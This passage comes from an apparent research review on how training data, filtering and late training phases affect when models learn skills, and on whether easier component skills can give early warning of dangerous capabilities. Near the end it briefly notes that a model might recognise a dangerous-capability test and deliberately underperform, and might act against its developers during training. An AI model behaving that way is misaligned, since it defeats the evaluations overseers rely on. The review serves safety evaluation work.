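Small models learn too little about dangerous subjects for researchers to measure a decline in that knowledge, so two further studies tested medical knowledge instead. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. They removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents.

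In one study, removing medical tokens from the training data left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained without medical tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. The factor of 7,000 comes from comparing models of different sizes, so it doesn't mean that a single run would learn medicine 7,000 times later. The results do show that a model can be much weaker in one subject than in related ones.

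Removing tokens probably worked better because models can learn from short passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. A count of documents on a hazardous subject can therefore miss some of the training text about it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

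They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers until their loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model. The largest suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed by a model with filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Suppression raised the largest model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 4.09, compared with 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects.

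Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens, and far less than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. The two figures measure different things. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer WMDP questions, so the factor of 20 may not apply to hazardous facts.

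Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through pretraining multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 16.0, compared with 13.5 for starting at the beginning, but it harmed biology more. They suggest that models at first use the same internal features for medicine and other subjects and separate them later, and that larger models separate them sooner. If so, early suppression should harm other subjects most in small models. But even in the smallest model, starting at the beginning harmed biology less than starting late. The researchers also did not examine the features directly.

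### Adding security text

Adding text about one subject can also change a model's skill in that subject more than in others. Ovadia and colleagues used a language model to rewrite public sources on security as explanations, textbook chapters and short questions with answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the roughly 1.2 billion tokens this produced, then fine-tuned it on general and security conversations. The model averaged 62.4% on 13 security tests, compared with 48.6% for the standard Qwen3 model, and 84.5% on four general tests, compared with 82.5%.

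The gain varied widely even among security tests. The score rose from 9.4% to 60.2% on one threat-analysis task, but only from 78.0% to 82.8% on the computer security questions in MMLU. Some of the improvement must come from the fine-tuning, which also included security material. But another model, trained on twice as much security text in its original form and then given the same fine-tuning, did worse on nearly all the tests, so the form of the text matters as well as the amount.

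### When hazardous knowledge appears in training

No published study appears to track hazardous knowledge or security skills across pretraining checkpoints. Ovadia and colleagues followed three security tasks, but only during reinforcement learning after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models, which would allow such a study, but nobody seems to have reported WMDP scores for those checkpoints.

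On the biology questions that models can't easily guess, the unfiltered model scored 43% after training on 550 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which trained on about seven times as many tokens, scored 58%. Models may keep gaining this knowledge long after they have learned simple skills such as copying. But these are finished models that also differ in their data and training settings, so comparing them gives only a rough hint and can't show exactly when models learn this knowledge.

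The filtering experiments show that a model's progress in general skills poorly predicts when it will learn a particular hazardous subject. Two models can have nearly the same general scores while only one knows the specialist biology, because their developers treated a small part of the corpus differently. This probably applies less to computer security, where a model can build on its general programming skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text.

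## How late training phases change the order

Mid-training usually changes both the mixture of text and the learning rate. It can make a chosen subject far more common in the training data shortly before training ends, whereas filtering removes a subject from the data.

Late in training, the data mixture shifts away from general web pages. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ingredients as filtered web text, code, mathematics, questions with answers, synthetic textbooks and step-by-step reasoning. SmolLM2, a small open model, was trained on no dedicated mathematics data for its first 6 trillion tokens, after which the share rose to 5%, 10% and finally 14%. When examples of a rare skill become common in this way, a model that was far from learning the skill may learn it within a few billion tokens.

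A falling learning rate can raise scores without any new examples. At a high rate, each batch moves the weights so far that they keep overshooting, and this noise lowers the score of every checkpoint. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training to travel through a river valley. At a high rate, the model moves along the river but stays partway up the slopes. Lowering the rate brings it down to the river, and the loss drops quickly to reflect progress the model had already made. If accuracy on a skill was just below a threshold, it can cross it at this point.

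### The Olmo 3 recipe

Ettinger and colleagues publish a full recipe. After 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model read 100 billion tokens of this mixture:

| Kind of text | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Questions with answers | 13.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |
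| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% |

More than half of this text was synthetic. The learning rate started at about 0.0002, well above the 0.00003 that the team lists for the end of pretraining, and fell linearly to zero. So, at least at first, the new text changed the weights more than the last web pages of pretraining did. The model then trained on another 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents.

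| Tests | After pretraining | After mid-training | After long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Questions with written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |

Mid-training used 1.7% as many tokens as pretraining but raised the mathematics score by more than all of pretraining had. The rise is too large to be due to chance. When the team ran mid-training twice on the 32-billion-parameter model, with the data in different orders, mathematics rose from 48.4 to 66.8 in one run and 65.4 in the other. The last column shows that a later phase can also undo some of the gain. With a threshold of 55%, the smaller model would count as having learned mathematics in mid-training and lost it again in the next stage.

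### Targeted mathematics data

The team chose the mathematics data by running short trials from a pretrained checkpoint. Each trial used half web text and half text from one source. The team reported the change in score per billion tokens from that source.

| Source | Billions of tokens | MATH, points per billion | MATH, total | MMLU, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMATH, solutions as programs | 0.24 | +20.7 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
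| TinyMATH, solutions as conversations | 0.90 | +12.5 | +11.2 | −1.6 |
| CraneMath, rewritten web pages | 4.34 | +4.3 | +18.5 | 0.0 |
| FineMath4+, selected web pages | 6.89 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +0.2 |
| MegaMath-Web, ordinary web pages | 5.00 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +0.2 |

The more closely a data source was targeted at MATH, the more it raised the MATH score per token. Scores on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, stayed flat or fell, with the largest drop per token from the most targeted data. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking".

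Dividing by the number of tokens exaggerates both effects. The first tokens of any source tend to help most, which favours small sources, and the programs' loss of 2.9 MMLU points per billion tokens is a total loss of only 0.7 points. TinyMATH also has an advantage on MATH, because the team made it by generating 100 variants of each problem in MATH's training set. A larger set of synthetic problems gives better evidence of a trade-off. Training on 5 billion tokens of it raised the score on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, by 38 points and lowered MMLU by 3.

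### How a late phase moves a skill in the order

Suppose that pretraining uses 4 trillion tokens and the late phase uses 200 billion. Text that exercises skill A makes up 0.01% of pretraining and 5% of the late phase, so it is 500 times as common in the late phase. The model trains on 400 million tokens of this text in pretraining and 10 billion in the late phase, which means that about 96% of them come in the last 5% of the run.

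Suppose the model needs 1 billion relevant tokens to learn each skill, and compare A with two skills whose shares stay constant throughout.

| Skill | Share in pretraining | Share in late phase | Learned if the mixture never changes | Learned with the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 5% | after 10 trillion tokens (never reached) | after 4.012 trillion |
| B | 0.024% | 0.024% | after 4.17 trillion | after 4.17 trillion |
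| C | 0.05% | 0.05% | after 2 trillion | after 2 trillion |

With the late change in mixture, the model learns skill A second instead of never. A overtakes B, even though B was more than twice as common for 95% of the run. A can't overtake C, because the model had already learned C when the mixture changed. A late phase can therefore reorder only the skills the model hasn't learned yet.

The model needs 12 billion tokens of the late phase to finish learning A, so with checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart the skill would seem to appear all at once. If A is so rare in pretraining that the model forgets each example before seeing the next, the model starts the late phase having learned none of A and needs 20 billion tokens instead. A learning rate that falls linearly to zero would still be at 90% of its starting value at that point. The same arithmetic applies to hazardous text that a developer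 filters out of the main corpus but leaves in the late mixture.

### Why the very end can be too late

The example treats every late token as equally useful, but a model may retain little of what it reads in its last steps. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by going back over the training data with the finished model. Their training re-evaluation curve is

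L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch from step t, θ_T are the final weights and L is the loss. All the batches come from the same mixture, so if the model retained them equally well, the curve would be flat. In practice it has a valley, and the batches there are the ones the model retained best.

The shape depends largely on the learning rate and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, the update from step i contributes to the final weights in proportion to

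c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of weight decay. An early update has many later steps to shrink it, while a very late one is tiny from the start because the learning rate is almost zero. Early updates also fit the final model less well, because the rest of the network has changed since. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this by predicting the depth of the valley as c^0.5 × t^m, where t is now the fraction of training completed and m is a fitted exponent.

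In the hypothetical example below, the learning rate falls linearly to zero, m is 4, and the product of the peak learning rate, λ and the number of steps is 10.

| Point in training | Learning rate, compared with peak | Part of the update that survives | Contribution (product of the two) | Predicted retention, compared with the best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
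| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Data work best when placed about 90% of the way through training, and data in the last 1% work about as well as data at 70%.

The researchers tested whether the valley is also the best place for valuable data by training 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, with 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. When the learning rate dropped suddenly to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was just before the drop, even though the ordinary loss fell fastest after it. When they continued training a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model, mathematics text helped more halfway through the extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates tested. But the highest rate produced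 both the deepest valley and the worst loss on new mathematics text. A low loss on old batches can reflect memorisation, so the curves are a guide to timing only within one training setup.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from over 250 runs. With a fixed budget of mathematics text, introducing the mathematics early, mixed with web text, worked better than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, but the reverse was true when the rate was constant. In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, the best results came from keeping it high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining training.

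These experiments measured loss on code or mathematics text, and the effect on test scores may be small. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), four schedules with the same average share of mid-training data produced mathematics scores between 24.0% and 24.8% and MMLU scores between 40.0% and 40.2%.

Repetition can also limit the benefit of late data, because the best sources are often small and have to be reused. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models tolerate fewer repeats when the learning rate begins to fall earlier. This may be because a model memorises the details of repeated text more closely at a low learning rate.

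### Llama 3's annealing results

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding the training problems of GSM8K and MATH to the annealing data improved Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta attributes this to the larger model already being able to reason well enough without such examples. Re-evaluation curves might explain the result.

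Bergsma and colleagues point instead to how short the phase was. The 405-billion-parameter model annealed on its last 40 million tokens, which is only about three steps at 16 million tokens per batch. The learning rate began this phase at a hundredth of its peak and fell to zero, so the updates were too few and too small to have much effect.

This account assumes that Meta used 40 million tokens to test the mathematics problems on the larger model, but Meta doesn't say how many it used. The 40 million figure comes from the recipe for the released model. When Meta used annealing to judge new datasets on the 8-billion-parameter model, it trained on 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as many. If the test on the larger model was also that long, the curve can't explain the missing gain.

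Olmo 3's results partly support Meta's view. Its larger model started mid-training with a much higher mathematics score and gained 21 points, compared with 36 for the smaller one. But 21 points is a large gain, so a strong model can still benefit from a late phase of 100 billion tokens. Annealing the same large Llama model once for three steps and once for several thousand would settle the matter.

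### Teaching a skill or revealing one

A model's score on a skill can rise after mid-training even if the late data didn't teach the skill. The model may already have had it, and the lower learning rate or practice with the test's format may have made it visible. Researchers often can't separate these causes using the training record. For example, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil model, describes a run in which the loss dropped just as the learning rate, data mixture and sequence length all changed.

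Researchers can measure the effect of the learning rate alone by lowering it while keeping the data the same. Bergsma and colleagues cite such a run on Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had fallen only to a tenth of its peak during pretraining. Training it on another 300 billion tokens of the same mixture while the rate fell to zero raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 51.5%. The extra text added less than 4% to the training data, so most of the gain probably came from the lower rate.

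Researchers can measure the effect of the data by starting several runs from one checkpoint, lowering the learning rate in the same way and varying only the mixture. *KletterMix* (2026) uses this design to test German text on Olmo 3, and Ettinger and colleagues used it too. After 5 billion tokens of web text alone, their model scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 7.9 on the HumanEval programming problems. When synthetic reasoning replaced some of the web text, it scored 26.8 and 19.5. In a longer comparison, over 100 billion tokens, the mathematics score was 27.5 with a mixture that had no mathematics, code or reasoning, and 57.3 with the final mixture. Most of Olmo 3's gain in mathematics therefore came from the data, not the learning rate.

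The effect of late curated text can also depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested two schedules, each with and without more curated text in the last tenth of training. The added curated text helped when the rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. It slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along, perhaps because the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

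Even when late training data cause a gain, they may have taught only part of the skill. Olmo 3's pretraining data included ordinary code, and its mid-training data added examples of filling a gap in the middle of a program. The model scored 0.1 on gap-filling tests after mid-training on a mixture without code, and 31.7 with the final mixture. The late data clearly taught the model to handle the format, but it may already have learned most of what it needed to predict the missing code during pretraining.

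Format can also hide a skill completely. When the team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began putting them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary words, the model scored 46.0. The model could presumably still do the arithmetic with the special markers, but the scoring software could no longer find its answers.

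Leaked test questions are another possible cause of a late jump. Ettinger and colleagues found complete sets of benchmark questions in some of their sources and removed them. Scores then fell on some tests, including one of reading comprehension, but rose on GSM8K.

A stronger test of whether late data teaches a skill would give the same data to a second model whose pretraining lacked related material. If both models learned equally fast, the late data taught the skill, but if the second model needed far more data, the first had learned much of what it needed during pretraining. Marosi and Antal's chess models fit the second case, since they learned to respond to check with a small fraction of the data that an untrained model needs. The same is probably true of mathematics in Olmo 3. The 240 million tokens of TinyMATH programs raised its MATH score by 5 points, and that is very little text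 for learning competition mathematics from scratch.

### Orders measured on pretraining checkpoints alone

Most of the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues used come from before any late phase, so the order they found describes how skills appear during training on the main data mixture, usually at a fairly high learning rate. A skill that appears only in a late phase, such as filling gaps in code, would count as never learned, even though the finished model has it.

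The high learning rate also makes pretraining checkpoints look weaker than they are. For example, if a model scores 77% on a task at a high rate but would score 82% at a lower one, a threshold of 80% would date the task too late. The order of tasks would change little if the noise affected them all equally, but it probably lowers scores more on tasks that need several correct tokens in a row.

Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this while training Olmo 3. For the smaller model, they lowered the learning rate to zero in short side runs at regular intervals and tested the results. This took too much compute for the larger model, so they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart, which also reduces noise. Studies of the order in which models learn skills could use either method.

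Late phases have also grown into a substantial part of training. Mo and colleagues report that Qwen3 followed 30 trillion tokens of general text with 5 trillion of selected text, and that Apple's model followed 6.3 trillion with 1 trillion. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report a larger share for Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its annealing phase used 6.58 trillion of its 26.68 trillion training tokens, or about a quarter.

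| Kind of text | Main phase | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Academic and encyclopaedic text | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Instructions with responses | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The changes are much milder than the 500-fold increase in the worked example. The shares of German and instructions roughly doubled, and mathematics became slightly rarer because the main phase already contained a lot of it. A phase like this may reorder skills less abruptly than Olmo 3's, but it has far more time to do so. At these shares, about 40% of all the German text in Soofi S's training came in the annealing phase.

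The learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak over the first 5 trillion tokens of that phase and then stayed constant. The team also tried lowering it to zero, but discarded the result because scores did not clearly improve. Nemotron-4 did improve with a final decay, probably because its learning rate had much further to drop.

No study cited here has followed a broad set of skills through a late training phase to see when each is learned. Researchers could run Liu and colleagues' tasks on Olmo 3's mid-training checkpoints to see which skills move earlier or later in the order.

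## Can easier skills give warning of dangerous ones?

A developer who wants to know whether a model is close to being dangerous can test it on something easier first. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The dangerous capability has components that people can identify and test.
2. Models acquire these components before the capability itself.
3. The gap is long enough for developers to notice the warning and act on it.
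4. An order seen in past models will hold for the next one.

### Who relies on the argument

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, which are the minimal abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way, for example through cyberattacks. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how near a model is to such a level. They also set an alert threshold, low enough to catch a model that might reach the level before its next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version, it planned to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The 2026 version allows more frequent tests if rapid progress makes the buffer seem inadequate.

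Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find the same idea in the first version of Anthropic's safety policy and, less explicitly, in OpenAI's. They consider its assumptions poorly supported. Anthropic now commits to less in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company admits that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, though it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may make sense for one risk, the automation of research.

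### Whether dangerous capabilities have testable components

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) defines "precursory capabilities" as smaller components that a model needs before it can have a larger capability. For instance, a model can't reason about the need to undermine human oversight unless it can reason about people's ability to affect the model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies maintain a common list of such components. When writing their cybersecurity questions, Li and colleagues similarly divided an attack into reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and what follows.

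These lists describe how a person would go about the task, and a model may do it differently. Small transformers, for example, learned addition from the highest digit down, the reverse of the order taught in school. But some components are necessary under any method. For example, a model can't exploit a flaw in a program unless it finds the flaw or someone points it out.

A component skill is useful as a warning only if it is necessary for the dangerous capability and missing from safe models. The components most certain to be necessary tend to be very general. For example, an attacker's model must be able to read code, but every capable model can do that, so a test of code reading would flag all of them.

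*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* measured false alarms of this kind in small transformers. The skill was copying repeated sequences, and the warning sign was the formation of previous-token heads, which copying needs. In one artificial language, looking at the previous token was also useful for other reasons, and the heads formed in all ten models that had been prevented from learning to copy, giving a false alarm each time. When the alarm also required early signs of copying in the model's output, there were no false alarms in those ten models.

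### Whether the components come first

Among the 76 composite cases in the study by Liu and colleagues, the composite appeared before one component in 19 and before both in three. Suppose that each composite has exactly two components and stands for a dangerous capability. A developer who watches one component, chosen at random, will pick the late one in half of the 19 cases. The share of missed warnings is then

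(19 × ½ + 3) / 76 ≈ 16%

If the developer watches both components and raises the alarm when either appears, the composite comes before the alarm in three of the 76 cases, or about 4%. With only three such cases, the true rate could be between 1% and 11%, even if all 76 were independent.

These figures are optimistic because "no earlier" includes ties. If a component and its composite appear at the same checkpoint, the developer gets no warning. The study doesn't give the number of ties, but in Wang's reanalysis of some of the same curves, about half of all comparisons were ties. The last column of the table assumes that the composite tied with both components in half of the 54 remaining cases.

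| When the developer raises the alarm | Composite strictly first | No advance warning, counting assumed ties |
|---|---|---|
| When one component, chosen at random, appears | 16% | 52% |
| When either component appears | 4% | 39% |
| When both components have appeared | 29% | 64% |

Raising the alarm only after a model has learned both components would cause fewer false alarms but miss far more cases. The first-letter task's strict answer format probably explains all three cases in which the composite came before both components, so this fault in the test probably makes the components look less useful as warnings than they are.

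String tasks may also be a poor guide to dangerous skills. Their components, such as translating a word or writing it in capitals, are common in ordinary text and usually more common than the combination, which favours the expected order. In a specialist field, a component may be rarer than the combination, or a filter may have removed it. String tasks also lack the many steps, tools and corrections of a real cyberattack.

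Testing a model on single steps can give early warning that it may learn to do a long task. If a task has ten steps and errors are independent, a model must get each step right about 93% of the time to complete the task in half its attempts. A warning set to trigger at 50% success on a single step should therefore come well before the model can do the whole task. The warning comes less far ahead if the model can notice a failed step and retry it.

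Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which even a well-chosen component would give no warning, because some third factor produces it and the dangerous capability together. Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, could be such a factor. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. Nobody could have foreseen that change from the order in which the model learned its skills during training.

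### Whether the gap is long enough

The faster a model trains, the less warning time a given gap in tokens provides. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) reports in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. A 100-day run on 12 trillion tokens, about as many as K2-V2 used in pretraining, would cover 120 billion tokens a day, or 5 billion an hour.

| Gap between component and target | Time in this run |
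|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens (the stated checkpoint spacing in the study by Liu and colleagues) | 4 hours |
| 100 billion | 20 hours |
| 300 billion | 2.5 days |
| 1 trillion | 8 days |

A developer who uses more chips and finishes in half the time also halves the warning.

The gap between the warning sign and the skill may be longer for skills that arrive late. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the sign typically appeared 84% of the way from the start of training to the arrival of the skill. If that fraction held in the 100-day run, the sign would appear about eight days before a skill that arrived on day 50, but less than eight hours before one that arrived on day 2. The fraction comes from a single skill in two-layer models, so these figures only illustrate how the gap would grow if it were proportional to arrival time.

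Developers may need longer than this to interpret a warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. At least two weeks passed between the first evidence and a firm judgement, which is longer than any gap in the table.

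A developer can gain time by pausing the run or by finishing it and holding back the model. This may be enough to prevent misuse, since outsiders would have no access to the model, but the developer needs good security to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it is not enough for a model that might act against its developers, because the danger could begin during training or internal use.

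Many early-warning tests compare successive models, so the warning they give also depends on how fast models improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a component skill appears at one level of loss and the dangerous capability appears when the loss is 0.02 lower. Developers would have had about 11 months between the two at the old rate, but would have only about 47 days at the new one, so both could appear between two quarterly tests.

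The faster rate may not last. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress could slow once the company has caught up, but warning time would still be short during the catch-up.

Pretraining loss also misses some of a model's progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer who tracked progress by loss alone would have expected almost no change between the two.

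### Whether the next model will keep the order

The public models learned simple skills in fairly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. However, some skills appear in only some runs of the same recipe, and a larger model may learn a rare fact that every small model fails to learn. A late training phase can also change the order, as when Olmo 3 gained more in mathematics during mid-training than in all of pretraining. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), whether precursors will always come before dangerous capabilities is unsettled and little studied.

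A developer doesn't need every detail of the order to repeat, though. Copying came before multiplication with every seed tested, and a component far easier than the target may come first just as reliably. A rule for timing can also still work after some changes to the training recipe. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, halving the learning rate made the gap between the warning sign and the skill 2.3 times as long in steps. But in all 80 runs analysed, the warning sign still came between 74% and 90% of the way to the skill's arrival. The rule then gave correct forecasts for five new runs at a learning rate it had not been fitted to.

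Other monitors in the same paper failed when the training method changed. In one image recognition experiment, the monitor that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under the original method but none under an altered one, because the change disrupted the features of training it relied on.

The same approach would be hard to apply to the largest models. Researchers knew in advance which internal structure a model needs for copying, but they don't know this for most dangerous capabilities. They were also able to train dozens of small models, including some that could never learn the skill, to measure how often the alarm was false. A company that trains one very large model has no such set of models for comparison.

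### Three ways to improve the warning

Developers can test more skills, test more often, or examine the training data.

| Response | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test several components and the target itself | a target that arrives before one of its components, or without any of them | components nobody thought of, and abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Test at more checkpoints | short gaps that would otherwise look like ties | skills that arrive together, and gains from later training or better scaffolding |
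| Count the relevant material in the data | rare subjects that are common enough to learn, including those added in a late phase | skills that come from general text, reinforcement learning or the user's prompt |

Testing more component skills reduces missed warnings but adds false ones. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, at least one will give a false alarm about 40% of the time. Developers may start to ignore the alarms. A test of the dangerous skill itself gives no advance notice, but developers can use it to stop a release. It is also the only one of these tests that doesn't depend on the order in which models learn skills. It can miss the skill if the testers use weaker scaffolding than an attacker would, or if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

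The benefit of extra checkpoints depends on the length of the gap. If checkpoints are s tokens apart and their timing is unrelated to when skills appear, the chance that one falls inside a gap of g tokens is g/s, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 5 billion tokens and checkpoints every 20 billion, the developer would get a warning only a quarter of the time. With checkpoints every 5 billion, the warning would always come, but on average only half the gap would remain. That is half an hour in the 100-day run, so the developer would need automatic tests and a rule for pausing the run.

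More frequent tests also help little if they measure the wrong thing. In the copying experiments, a rule based on training loss was as good as one based on previous-token heads at ranking the runs by when they learned to copy. But it typically gave 50 steps of warning instead of 975, because the loss fell only as the models were learning the skill.

Developers can count how often relevant material appears in the training data before training begins, while they can still change the mixture. The count is most useful for specialist facts, which a model can hardly learn without reading them. Larger models learn rarer facts, so developers have to judge the count against the size of the planned model. Even then the forecast is rough, because a model can pick up a fact from text the count may miss, such as passages in another language or documents about something else.

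Counting how much training text exercises each skill can also help developers choose which components to test. If text that exercises a component is much rarer than text that exercises the dangerous capability, the model may learn the capability first, just as networks learned common child tasks first in the work of Minniti and colleagues. The developer should then look for a more common component to test.
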